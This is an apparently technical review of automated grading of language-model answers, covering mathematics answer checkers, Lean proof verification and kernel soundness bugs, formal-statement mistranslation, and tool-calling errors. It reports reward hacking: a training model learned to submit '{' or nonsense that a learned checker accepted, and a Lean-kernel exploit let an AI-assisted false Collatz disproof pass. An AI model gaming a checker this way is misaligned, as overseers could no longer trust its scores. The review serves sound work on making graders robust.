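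Huang and colleagues also built hybrid checkers, in which a language model reviews only the answers that Math-Verify does not accept. With general-verifier, a small model trained for this work, false rejections fell to between 0.4% and 2.4% on the four mathematics datasets. At least 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

These rates can change when a model trains against the checker. In one of Huang and colleagues' runs, a hybrid with a different trained checker worked normally for about 450 steps. The model in training then learned to submit a single "{" or long strings of nonsense, which the checker accepted. Math-Verify could not prevent this because the hybrid sent every answer that Math-Verify did not accept to the trained checker. When the researchers tested general-verifier on deliberately bad answers, it accepted 18.1% of the nonsense strings. Another trained model, xVerify-3B-Ia,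 which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning, accepted none of them.

Other measurements differ widely. Gupta and Joshi cite a study on the MATH-500 benchmark in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. They also report a model-based checker that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

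*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) found one error in 114 test cases based on MATH-500, when a language model accepted an empty answer. But the researchers wrote these cases themselves, and many were simple, such as exact copies of the reference answer or whole numbers off by one. Systems called "model-based checkers" also differ too much for a single error rate to describe them all.

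### Parsing failures and failures of the algebra

VERL rejected about 14% of correct answers on average across the four mathematics datasets, compared with 7% to 8% for the two checkers that read LaTeX. Better handling of notation therefore seems to remove about half of these errors without harder algebra.

Extraction can fail even when the comparison is trivial. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), rules extracted a final answer from only 74.1% of 95,072 responses to exam questions with whole-number answers. When they extracted one, the rule-based verdict agreed with GPT-5's 99.31% of the time. Some of the other 25.9% of responses may have contained no final answer, so they are not necessarily all false rejections.

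Small changes in settings also have large effects. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of them. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle.

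The parser also has to process the reference answer. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing can change the reference expression, and the algebra system then compares the candidate with the wrong formula. These problems affected public rankings. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company re-evaluated all 3,751 models on its leaderboard after finding that the mathematics scoring was faulty.

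*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) lists three correct answers that SymPy-based checking rejected. In one, the reference is −4ni, with the imaginary unit i in upright type, and the candidate is −4in, with the i in italics. The order of the factors does not change the product, so the parser probably read one i as the imaginary unit and the other as a variable. Another pair differs mainly in the name of the index in an infinite product and in a few introductory words.

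Some false rejections come from missing context rather than notation or algebra. In Huang and colleagues' data, a checker rejected 45° when the reference was π/4. The two are equal if π/4 is an angle in radians, which only the question can establish. *StudyBench* (2026) found similar cases in answers to science problems, such as k and k_B as names for the same constant. Its rules accepted 739 answers, and a language model accepted another 1,753 that the rules had rejected. If the language model was always right, the rules falsely rejected about 70% of the correct answers.

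A checker can avoid many of these errors by giving no verdict when a step fails. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a checker of this kind, which extracts the answer, parses it and compares it symbolically. The checker made no false acceptances in 400 responses, which puts the rate below 0.75% with 95% confidence. Those responses include correct ones, so the limit for wrong answers alone is higher. When the checker disagreed with a strong language model, it had usually failed to parse a correct answer.

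Rule-based checkers are not always this cautious with complicated answers. Aggarwal and colleagues collected cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's model o3 disagreed about equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. They chose equal numbers of cases that only Math-Verify accepted and that only o3 accepted. Two people judged each case and agreed on 168 of them, and o3 was right in 158 of those (94.05%). The judges found 93 of the pairs not equivalent. Since o3 made only ten errors, Math-Verify must have falsely accepted at least 83 of these pairs. Because of how the cases were selected, this count can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, but it shows that an answer can pass a symbolic check and still be wrong.

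## What does a Lean proof establish, and what does it leave open?

Lean accepts a statement as a theorem only with a complete formal proof, which it checks against fixed rules, whereas a computer algebra system can report that two answers are equal without giving a proof. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) divides the problem of believing a formal proof into two questions: whether the proof derives the formal statement in the given logic, and whether the formal statement means what its author claims. A machine can answer the first question but not the second, because answering the second requires comparing a formal statement with an informal one.

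### Statements as types and proofs as terms

Every expression in Lean has a type. For example, the type of 3 is the natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. To check a proof, Lean works out the expression's type and compares it with the statement.

Lean's documentation has an example about the function `or`, which returns `true` if its first input is `true` and otherwise returns its second input. The theorem is that `or true b = true` for every truth value b, and the whole proof is the term `rfl`, which proves any statement of the form a = a. `rfl` works here because Lean can compute `or true b` without knowing b, and the result is `true`. Two expressions that become the same through computation are called definitionally equal.

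People seldom write long proof terms by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that search for a proof or carry out a routine argument and then produce a term. A small program called the kernel checks the term. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks proof terms, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system. For example, a bug in the tactic `grind` made it treat some equal values as different and, in one case, produce a faulty proof, which the kernel rejected.

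This arrangement suits a grader because it does not matter whether a person, a tactic or a language model wrote the proof. The kernel needs only the finished term and the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems that the term refers to.

### What else does the grader have to trust?

Lean's editor shows two blue check marks next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The marks can appear even if the proof relies on an earlier theorem that nobody has proved. An author can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean then accepts the theorem without proof, as an axiom.

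The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by earlier theorems. Three are standard. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty type, and `Quot.sound` is a rule for treating related objects as equal. Anything else on the list needs an explanation. Lean's manual describes this check and several stricter ones:

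| Possible problem | Check | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A proof is missing | `#print axioms` | `sorryAx` appears in the list |
| The author added an axiom | `#print axioms` | The name of the axiom appears |
| The proof relies on compiled code | `#print axioms` | `Lean.trustCompiler` appears or, since version 4.29, a separate axiom for each computation |
| A program added a theorem without sending it through the kernel | lean4checker, which runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | lean4checker reports an error |
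| The code makes a different statement look like the intended one | comparator, which uses a separate trusted copy of the statement | The statements do not match |
| The kernel has a bug | An independent kernel | The kernels disagree |

Compiled code can run a large calculation much faster than the kernel can. But the grader's result then depends on the correctness of Lean's compiler and of every compiled function that replaces a library function's definition. The independent checkers cannot check these proofs because they have no access to the compiler.

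The manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. A grader that judges proofs by language models should therefore use comparator, which the manual recommends for high-risk cases:

1. Someone writes the theorem statement in a trusted "challenge" file, with `sorry` as its proof.
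2. The candidate supplies a "solution" file with a theorem of the same name and a real proof.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and exports the proof.
4. Outside the sandbox, it compares the statement with the challenge, checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel.

Comparator can also use nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. The sample configuration in Lean's package directory leaves nanoda off, so a developer who copies it checks proofs with only one kernel.

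The trusted file prevents a candidate from proving an easier theorem under the right name. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives examples of such substitutions. An author can prove a complicated statement named `TheRiemannHypothesis` that is not the Riemann hypothesis, or redefine the natural numbers so that a different theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. An author can even define the statement 2 + 2 = 5 without proving it, and Lean will report no error, so a grader that looks only for error messages would accept it.

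These checks also assume that Lean's logic is consistent, meaning it cannot prove a contradiction. Carneiro showed in 2019 that it is consistent if ordinary set theory, extended with certain very large infinite sets, is consistent. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) reported an error in a technical lemma from that work. He explained that the consistency result does not need the lemma, but that the old proof no longer applies directly because of changes in Lean 4.

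### Kernel bugs in 2026

A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. According to Carneiro, nobody reported one in Lean 3's kernel during its whole release history. Lean 4 added features to the kernel, mainly for speed, and these introduced some bugs.

The Lean developers fixed several bugs in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026). The bug let a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel prove anything. Such a program already had simpler ways to do this, and comparator was not vulnerable.

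Another bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. The Lean developers' postmortem, which skybrian excerpts at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the error to how the kernel handled nested inductive types. These types can have parameters that their elements never use, and the kernel dropped such parameters without checking them when it built a simpler auxiliary type. An invalid expression in one of them could lead the kernel to accept a proof of `False`, from which every statement follows. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the invalid expression, so the definition had to go directly to the kernel.

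The bug also affected comparator, according to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026). Kumar's proof passed a week-old version of nanoda too, because the proof used an invalid expression that Lean's kernel and nanoda failed to reject due to different bugs. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a small example, and nanoda's bug was already fixed. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

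Pollack recommended rechecking proofs with independent programs, which is still good advice because a false proof then has to exploit a bug in every checker. But if someone has designed the proof to pass them all, multiplying the checkers' error rates does not give the probability that it will succeed. Some checkers are also not fully independent. The kernel in Carneiro's Lean4Lean had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code.

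A further review led to more fixes. The kernel section of Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) describes four changes as fixes for soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of these bugs affected comparator when it ran without an external checker such as nanoda. Lean (2026) also runs a public arena where anyone can submit a kernel, so that disagreements between kernels expose bugs.

Errors outside the kernel can also make an invalid proof appear to pass. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that received blue check marks in Lean 4.33.1. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts part of a string, and it affected every stable version up to that one. The company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

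These bugs are unlikely to hide an honest mistake in a proof. They matter more when Lean is a source of reward in training, because the model can learn to exploit them, as it can with gaps in a test suite. A grader used this way needs current versions of at least two kernels, and a surprising success, such as the solution of a famous problem, deserves a closer look.

### Checking a proof and searching for one

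When the candidate supplies a formal proof, the grader's query consists of a statement and that proof. The proof is a certificate, like a witness in NP, so the grader can recheck it without trusting the candidate or knowing how anyone found it. A transcript of tests at random points is weaker evidence, because the candidate may have chosen the "random" values. Pollack makes the same point about written records of coin tosses in probabilistic proofs.

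If the candidate supplies only an answer or an argument in English, somebody has to search for a formal proof, and no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has one. A program that checked every possible proof in order of length would eventually find a proof if there was one, but otherwise it would run forever. Practical provers use language models and tactics to search much more selectively, and they stop after a time limit.

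An accepted Lean proof establishes the formal statement, apart from the risks described above, but a failed search does not refute it. The statement may be false, or the prover may have missed a proof. Some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof in Lean, assuming its logic is consistent. One example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers.

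To refute a statement, the grader needs a proof of its negation. It can run a prover on both and give no verdict if neither search succeeds. Suppose 80 of 100 candidates are correct and the prover finds proofs for 70% of those. It then confirms 56 candidates and leaves 44 unproved, of which 24 are correct. A grader that treated "unproved" as "wrong" would be mistaken about more than half of the candidates it rejected.

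A rejected proof is equally weak evidence against the statement. With the definition of `or` above, `or b true = true` is also true for every b, but `rfl` does not prove it. Lean can't compute the result without a value for the first input, so the proof needs separate cases for b = true and b = false. Proofs can also stop working when Lean changes. The Lean community warns that a standalone file may compile on one computer and fail on another with a different version of Lean or Mathlib, its mathematics library. A proof should therefore come with a project that records the exact versions.

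### Short proofs that take a long time to check

Unlike a witness in NP, a Lean proof can be very short and still need a very long computation to check.

Suppose a Lean function run(p, x, t) simulates program p on input x for t steps and returns `true` if p accepts within that time. For an input of length n, consider the statement run(p, x, 2ⁿ) = true, with `rfl` as its proof. This query is short because the number of steps appears only as the expression 2ⁿ. Under Lean's rules, the proof is valid exactly when the simulation returns `true`.

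If a checker could decide in polynomial time whether any such proof is valid, it could solve in polynomial time every problem that an ordinary program solves in 2ⁿ steps. The time hierarchy theorem proves this impossible without relying on any unproved conjecture. So no checker that follows Lean's rules completely can run in time polynomial in the length of the query. The row of t marks in the derivation for P rules out such short queries.

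The proof is a single word, but with n = 40 the simulation has about 1.1 trillion steps and would take about 30 hours at ten million steps per second.

A different proof of the same statement may be much faster to check. Pollack gives the example of ack(100) − ack(100) = 0, where ack is the Ackermann function. The function grows so fast that computing both values is impractical, but it is easy to prove that n − n = 0 for every n, and the result follows. An author can also write out the steps of a calculation so that each is easy to check, but the written proof may become too long to store.

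Carneiro proved the stronger result that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a term has a given type under Lean's full rules. In a 2024 talk outlining the argument, he takes a Turing machine M and defines a function f that follows it step by step, returning 0 if M stops. Lean normally requires evidence that such a function will finish. Carneiro gets around this by assuming, falsely, that there is no infinite increasing sequence of natural numbers starting from 0. Under this assumption, the rules allow f to continue for as long as M runs. Deciding whether f computes to 0 would then mean deciding whether M ever stops, which no algorithm can do for all machines.

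The real kernel avoids the problem by accepting only some of the terms the full rules allow. It can therefore reject a valid proof but, apart from bugs, it will not accept an invalid one. Carneiro says such rejections are extremely rare in practice, and that authors can get around them by adding intermediate steps.

Resource limits cause false rejections too. Until version 4.33.0, one of the kernel's limits depended on how much memory the computer set aside for nested calculations. The same proof could therefore pass on one machine and fail on another, whereas an ideal oracle always gives the same answer to the same query. Lean now fixes this limit at a set value, which the user can raise. Reaching the limit, like a time-out in a test, is not evidence against the theorem.

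### A true theorem about a false claim

Suppose that a candidate claims there is a real number x with 1/x = 0. This is false as people ordinarily read it, because 1/x is never zero when x is not zero, and has no value when x is zero. A grader translates the claim into Lean and receives this proof:

```
import Mathlib

theorem reciprocal_can_be_zero : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

The statement is "there exists a real number x such that 1/x = 0". The proof is the pair of the number 0 and a library theorem which, applied to 1, states that 1/0 = 0.

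Lean requires a function to return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib has to give division by zero a value, and it uses 0. This convention is consistent, and it saves authors from proving that a denominator is non-zero every time they write a fraction. The theorem above is correct under this definition. Its proof contains no `sorry` and needs no unusual axioms, and every independent kernel should accept it.

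A faithful translation would state that there is an x with x ≠ 0 and 1/x = 0. Lean can prove that no such number exists, since multiplying 1/x = 0 by x gives 1 = 0. Adding the condition x ≠ 0 therefore turns a provable claim into a disprovable one.

The same convention can make a grader reject a correct answer. If a candidate writes x/x = 1, a reader will usually understand that x is not zero. But if the Lean translation covers every real x, the statement is false, because 0/0 = 0 in Lean, and a prover could easily disprove it. Running the prover on both the statement and its negation doesn't help here, because the prover will correctly refute a statement the candidate did not mean.

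The convention also affects the fraction from the MathWorks example, (x²+2x+1)/(x+1). At x = −1 the fraction becomes 0/0, which Lean defines as 0, so Lean would support the same wrong answer as the simplified formula.

### How formal statements go wrong

Formal Conjectures is a collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, many of them unsolved. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) divides the errors in such statements into five kinds:

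| Kind of error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Lean groups the symbols differently from what the author expected | `1 / 2 * n` means half of n, but the author wanted 1/(2n) |
| Semantic | A Lean type or operation differs from the usual one | 3 − 5 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers |
| Misrepresentation | The translation changes the claim | The author leaves out the condition that n is odd |
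| Reporting | The claim changed as people repeated it | A later article contains a typing error |
| Mathematical | The source itself is wrong or does not say what its author intended | A problem has a trivial solution that its author overlooked |

In the last two cases, even a perfect translation of the source gives the wrong formal statement. A grader could face the same problem with a badly worded exam question, and would have to decide whether to judge the candidate by the question's wording or by what the examiner probably wanted.

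Even a widely used benchmark can contain mismatches. Researchers test automatic provers on miniF2F, a set of competition and textbook problems with formal versions. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) discusses a 2003 American competition problem in which the second and fourth terms of a geometric sequence are 2 and 6, and contestants must choose a possible first term from five options. The square of the ratio between terms is 3, so the first term is 2/√3 or −2/√3, and only the negative value is among the options.

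The formal version required a proof that the first term has one of these two values. It included a solution that was not among the options and omitted the word "possible". Answering the question requires finding a value that can occur, but the formal statement only rules out all other values, so it would be true even if no such sequence existed. Both versions are correct, and Lean can prove the formal one, but they are not translations of each other.

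The researchers made two corrected versions of the benchmark, one of which includes the multiple-choice options in the formal statement. Herald, a model built to translate mathematics into Lean, and OpenAI's general model o4-mini both translated this problem correctly in the version without the options, but only o4-mini did so in the version with them. The form of a question can therefore affect whether a grader translates it correctly, though one problem is not enough to tell which model is generally better.

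Pollack points out that a reader can check what a theorem means by reading only its statement, its assumptions, and the definitions used in the statement, along with any definitions those depend on. For the reciprocal example, this means reading one line and looking up how Mathlib defines real division. The reader can skip the proof, which may run to thousands of pages.

People can also share this work. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its formal statements of well-known theorems and conjectures, including Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. For other theorems, the Lean community asks that an expert confirm that the formal statement matches the mathematical claim. If a grader marks a fixed set of exam questions, experts could likewise check each formal statement once, before any candidate answers it. When users ask new questions, the language model has to write the formal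 statement itself, and no tool can confirm that it matches an informal request.

### Automatic checks on a translation

Automatic checks can still find some bad translations. The simplest check is whether Lean accepts the statement as well formed. This catches misspelled names and mismatched types, but the false claim about 1/x passes.

In back-translation, a language model that has not seen the original question translates the formal statement into English, and the grader compares the result with the original. This can reveal a missing condition or a wrong quantifier. But the reciprocal theorem translates back as "there exists a real number x such that 1/x = 0", which matches the candidate's claim word for word. Back-translation would catch the error only if the model mentioned that Lean defines 1/0 as 0. It is likely to miss errors where the English and the Lean look alike but differ in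 meaning, especially if the same model translates in both directions.

Another check looks for contradictory conditions. If a translator writes "for every x with x > 5 and x < 3, x is prime", the theorem is provable because no such x exists. The grader can test for this by trying to prove `False` in Lean from the conditions alone. A proof shows that the conditions contradict each other, but failing to find one doesn't show that they are consistent.

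If a trusted formal version exists, the grader can try to prove that the new statement is equivalent to it. An unrestricted proof of equivalence is not enough, because any two theorems imply each other, even 2 + 2 = 4 and Fermat's Last Theorem. A useful test must limit the prover to simple rewriting, so that it can't prove each theorem separately. The test will then reject some faithful translations that are worded very differently.

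The grader can also inspect how the proof works. In the reciprocal example, the proof uses x = 0, which is suspicious in a claim about 1/x. If a proof never uses one of the main conditions, the claim may have been mistranslated, or the condition may have been unnecessary.

### Graders that translate reasoning into Lean

*Safe* (2025) presents a grader that applies Lean to the individual steps of a solution that a language model has written in ordinary language. The grader translates the steps into Lean 4 statements, runs an automated prover on them, and gives each step one of four states instead of a single score. The researchers tested it with several language models and mathematics datasets and concluded that it was effective. They also planned to release FormalStep, a collection of 30,809 formal statements for work on translation and proof search.

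Safe works on separate steps, so a successful proof is evidence for a particular part of the argument, and another person can inspect that proof. A numerical score from a language model provides no comparable evidence. Single steps are also usually easier to prove than a whole theorem.

Each step in a solution depends on what came before it. Suppose a solution contains the step "x² = 9, so x = 3". As a statement about all real numbers, this is false, because x could be −3. If the problem says that x is a length, the step is correct, but the translator has to include the condition x > 0. If it leaves this out, the prover will fail to prove the step, or may prove its negation, and the grader could reject a correct solution.

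Failed searches also add up over a long solution. If a prover has a 90% chance of proving each correct step, independently of the others, it proves every step of a correct ten-step solution only about 35% of the time. A grader that required a proof of every step would reject almost two thirds of such solutions, so it is better for the grader to keep unproved steps separate from disproved ones.

Even a proof of every step may not show that the final answer is correct. The steps can each follow from the previous ones but answer the wrong question, for example by finding a circle's radius when the task asked for its diameter. The solution can also set up the wrong equations. Lean will check the later algebra, but it can't check the equations against the word problem unless the grader translates that too.

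Lean can also help choose between several answers to a question. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) cites FANS, a system that does this with Lean 4. A selector needs only one accepted proof of a correct answer, so it can tolerate some failed searches. Mistranslation is a greater danger, because if it makes a wrong answer provable, that answer may be chosen over a correct one for which the prover found no proof.

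## What must the language model still decide, and how often does it choose or write the call wrongly?

A trusted tool answers whatever query it receives, but the language model still has to choose the query and decide what to conclude from the answers. These decisions are easiest to see in a task that no single tool can grade.

### Five decisions about one report

Suppose a town council has tried opening its library on Sundays and asks for a short report. It wants to know whether the trial made the library better used, and whether to continue. The candidate contains a Python script that summarises the daily visitor counts, a claim that visits rose by 12%, and a recommendation to keep the Sunday hours. A grader with Python and a search engine has to decide:

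1. Which claims matter. The recommendation rests on the 12%, so an error there is serious. If the report gives the wrong year for the library's foundation, the council can still use it.
2. Which of these claims a tool can settle. Python can run the script and recompute the percentage. It can also work out that €720 a week in Sunday wages for 240 extra visits comes to €3 a visit, but not whether €3 is a good price.
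3. Which tool to use. The claim is about this library, so the grader needs the council's own file of counts. A web search would return articles about Sunday opening elsewhere.
4. What specification to send. The grader has to turn "visits rose by 12%" into a calculation. It also has to decide what the script should do with a day that has no count, when the library may have been closed or the counter broken.
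5. How to weigh qualities that no tool measures. Suppose the script crashes on blank days, but the percentage is right and the recommendation is well argued. A councillor who will never run the script may rate the report highly, while an analyst who has to rerun it every month may not.

Exact arithmetic does not help with writing the specification. Suppose the file shows 20,000 visits in the ten weeks before the trial and 17,920 in the eight weeks of the trial, and opening hours rose from 50 to 56 a week:

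| What the grader compares | Before | During | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total visits | 20,000 | 17,920 | −10.4% |
| Visits per week | 2,000 | 2,240 | +12% |
| Visits per opening hour | 40 | 40 | none |

Python does all three calculations correctly. The report's figure is correct for visits per week, but a grader that compared total visits would reject it because the trial was two weeks shorter. If the council meant "busier while it is open", there was no change.

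Realistic grading instructions leave similar gaps. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of office tasks for agents, one of which is to mark students' homework. The agent must run each Python file to check for errors, then give 10 points if the file is correct and 0 otherwise. The instruction adds that the agent "could" look up the homework's requirements in a separate document. A file that only prints "done" runs without errors, so an agent that never opened the document might give it full marks.

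### Why a tool cannot confirm the encoding

It is tempting to let a tool check the specification as well. The difficulty is that a tool compares formal objects, and one side of this comparison is informal:

1. The council makes a request R in ordinary language, and the grader writes a formal specification S.
2. A tool can compare S with another formal object T, for example by running both on the same data or proving them equivalent.
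3. The result shows that S expresses R only if T already expresses R.
4. Whether T expresses R is the same kind of question as the one about S. Bringing in a further formal object U only moves it again.

At some point, a person or a language model has to read the request and judge what it means, and the tool's guarantee doesn't cover that judgment. Encoding can still be reliable, since almost any reader would turn "at least 40 times" into the same test.

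It also doesn't apply if the request is already formal, as when a candidate has to prove a theorem in a trusted Lean file. Somebody encoded that request earlier, and may have done it badly, as the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified show.

A language model is also a program and can read both R and S. Its opinion may be useful, but used this way, it is another grader with an error rate, not a trusted tool.

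A better reply is to have several models write specifications independently and compare them by machine. In the library case, a specification based on totals gives −10.4% and one based on weekly averages gives +12%, so the comparison exposes the problem. But if every model chose weekly averages and the council meant visits per hour, the models would all agree on the wrong specification.

The benefit of using a second model depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. Suppose each model misreads 10 of 100 requests, and they make the same mistake whenever they both misread one. If the errors are independent, both models misread about one request and they disagree on about 18. They agree on the other 82, and about 1% of those specifications are wrong. If instead confusing wording causes most of the errors, both models might misread the same eight requests, and each might misread two different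 ones. They would then disagree on only four requests, and about 8% of the specifications they agree on would be wrong, compared with 10% for one model alone.

Comparing two specifications can still make the user's work easier. When they disagree, a program can often find a small case where they give different answers, and the user can say which answer is right. For example, the council might find it hard to define "better used", but it could easily say whether 40 visits an hour both before and after the trial counts as an improvement.

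### A correct answer to the wrong question

A grader may also send a query to an unsuitable tool. If the tool returns an error, the grader can try again. The mistake is harder to detect when the query has the right form and the tool returns an ordinary answer.

Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, trained a model both to write tools and to use them. Their instructions for scoring new tools include an example of a bad tool, a function that takes a, b and c and solves aq² + bq + c = 0. The task is to solve equations such as q⁵ + 21q⁴ + 44q³ + 45 = 0. The function's name mentions quadratic equations, but its schema, the description that the calling model sees, contains no warning that the function can't solve other kinds.

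Suppose a grader used this solver to check a candidate that lists the three correct solutions. If the grader gave it the first three coefficients, 1, 21 and 44, the solver would correctly solve q² + 21q + 44 = 0 and return −18.6394 and −2.3606. One of these differs from a true solution by only 0.0004, so the output looks plausible, and the grader might conclude that the candidate got one solution right and two wrong.

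The grader has violated what complexity theory calls a promise, because the solver's answer bears on the original question only if the equation has degree two or less. More generally, misrouting is a failed reduction, in which the answer to the query doesn't settle the original question. The tool can't report the problem, because the query may be a valid question about something else.

The tool can check some promises itself. For example, a solver that accepted the full list of coefficients could return an error whenever the list had more than three entries. This wouldn't help with the web search about other libraries, since a search engine can't detect that the user cares about only one.

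Choosing the wrong tool seems to be a common mistake. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) examined 300 runs for each of several agents that work with images and text, and sorted their unnecessary calls into four kinds. For every model, calls to the wrong tool were the largest remaining category. The study counted calls that were both repetitive and made to the wrong tool as repetitive, so the true share of wrong-tool calls may be higher.

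### Recognising the need for a tool and calling it

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured how often models call a tool when they need one. They defined need separately for each model, counting a model as needing the tool for a question if it made at least one error in ten attempts without tools. They then made the tool available and recorded whether the model called it.

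The test used 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability, with a search service. The table gives each kind of error as a share of all questions:

| Model | Arithmetic: needed, not called | Arithmetic: called, not needed | TruthfulQA: needed, not called | TruthfulQA: called, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 17.9% | 13.2% |
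| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 18.7% | 23.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 15.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 20.1% | 12.7% |

Together, the two errors affected 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. This combined figure can be misleading for a grader. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B has a higher total than Llama-3.1-8B (41.7% against 38.5%), but most of its errors are unnecessary calls, which mainly add time. Llama-3.1-8B did not call the calculator for 74% of the problems where it needed one, compared with 24% for Qwen3-8B, and each missed call could lead a grader to a wrong verdict.

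The definition of need is strict, since one failure in ten attempts is enough. With 15 attempts instead of ten, the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool rose from 32.0% to 34.7%. The definition also doesn't account for whether the tool would help, and a search for a popular misconception may well return the misconception.

To find out where the errors arise, Cheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations. One probe predicts whether the model needs the tool, and another predicts whether it will call it. Both predictions were often accurate, though need was harder to predict for factual questions. In the last layers, just before the model starts its answer, the two signals were represented in nearly unrelated directions. The researchers also traced individual questions through Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most errors,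 the probe correctly predicted whether the model needed the tool, but the model did the opposite of what was needed. They call this the knowing-doing gap.

The name is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers trained the probe with the right answers, so its success shows that the activations contain information about need, but not that the model uses this information or has anything like a belief about it. They acknowledge that this probe's result is only correlational.

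Using the probe to force or block calls on new questions reduced the mismatch on arithmetic from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The mismatch on TruthfulQA fell by less, to 19.9% and 15.9%. This method requires access to the model's activations, which users of a closed model don't have.

Asking the model whether it needs a tool is much less effective. When the researchers asked each model this before it acted, the answers had little relation to the measured need. Llama-3.1-8B answered no for every question in TruthfulQA. Asking also changed what the models did next. It changed Qwen3-8B's decision about calling the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic problems, so a test that includes the question may not reflect normal behaviour.

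These models are small, and far stronger ones are now available. In Llama-3.1-70B, the two signals were just as unrelated at the end of the query, but the researchers report no mismatch rate for that model.

### Missing and unnecessary calls in newer models

Soni (2026) tested 19 models, including Grok-4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, on *ToolFailBench*, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a value from a tool, and the tool returns a made-up value that differs from what the model might remember. The other 250 need no tool.

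The models skipped a necessary call in 11.8% to 28.5% of the tasks that needed one. The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used the result properly in 86.3% of those tasks. Unnecessary calls were rare, at 1.6% or less for 17 of the models. The two exceptions, both Llama-3.1 models, called a tool in 78% and 98% of the tasks that needed none.

Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 98% rate, called the calculator for only 19% of the arithmetic problems in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. The prompts, tools and questions were different, and these differences apparently matter a great deal. A developer therefore can't assume that a routing error rate measured in one set-up will hold for a grader with its own prompt.

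Missing calls also cause most failures in longer tasks. *MANTRA* (2026) tests agents that must follow a manual, and 58% of the failed checks came from required calls that the agent never made. This figure doesn't show how often agents fail. The agents tended to change a record before doing the lookups that the manual required first. A grader would make the same mistake if it entered a mark before running the tests.

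Soni used a fixed program and two language models to label the runs, and notes that the models may miss the same errors. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) studies this problem in tests of tool use by comparing each benchmark's verdict with an expert's assessment of the same run. Some reported routing errors may therefore be grading errors by the benchmark.

### When a call makes the answer worse

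Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured whether each call helps. Seven models answered questions with no tool, with a tool they had to call, and with a tool they could choose to call. In one task, the tool was web search, and the models described 500 people, places or other things from real chat logs. Another language model scored the descriptions' factual accuracy from 0 to 1.

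GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it had to search. When it could choose, it searched for 32% of the descriptions and still scored 0.85, so its searches gained nothing on average. Picking the better result for each description in hindsight, with or without search, would have given 0.94. This upper limit is probably too high, because the better of two attempts usually beats a single attempt even if the tool is useless.

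For the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, search improved 44% of the descriptions that were poor or middling without it, but made 32% of the good ones worse. An additional search can therefore turn a grader's correct verdict into a wrong one.

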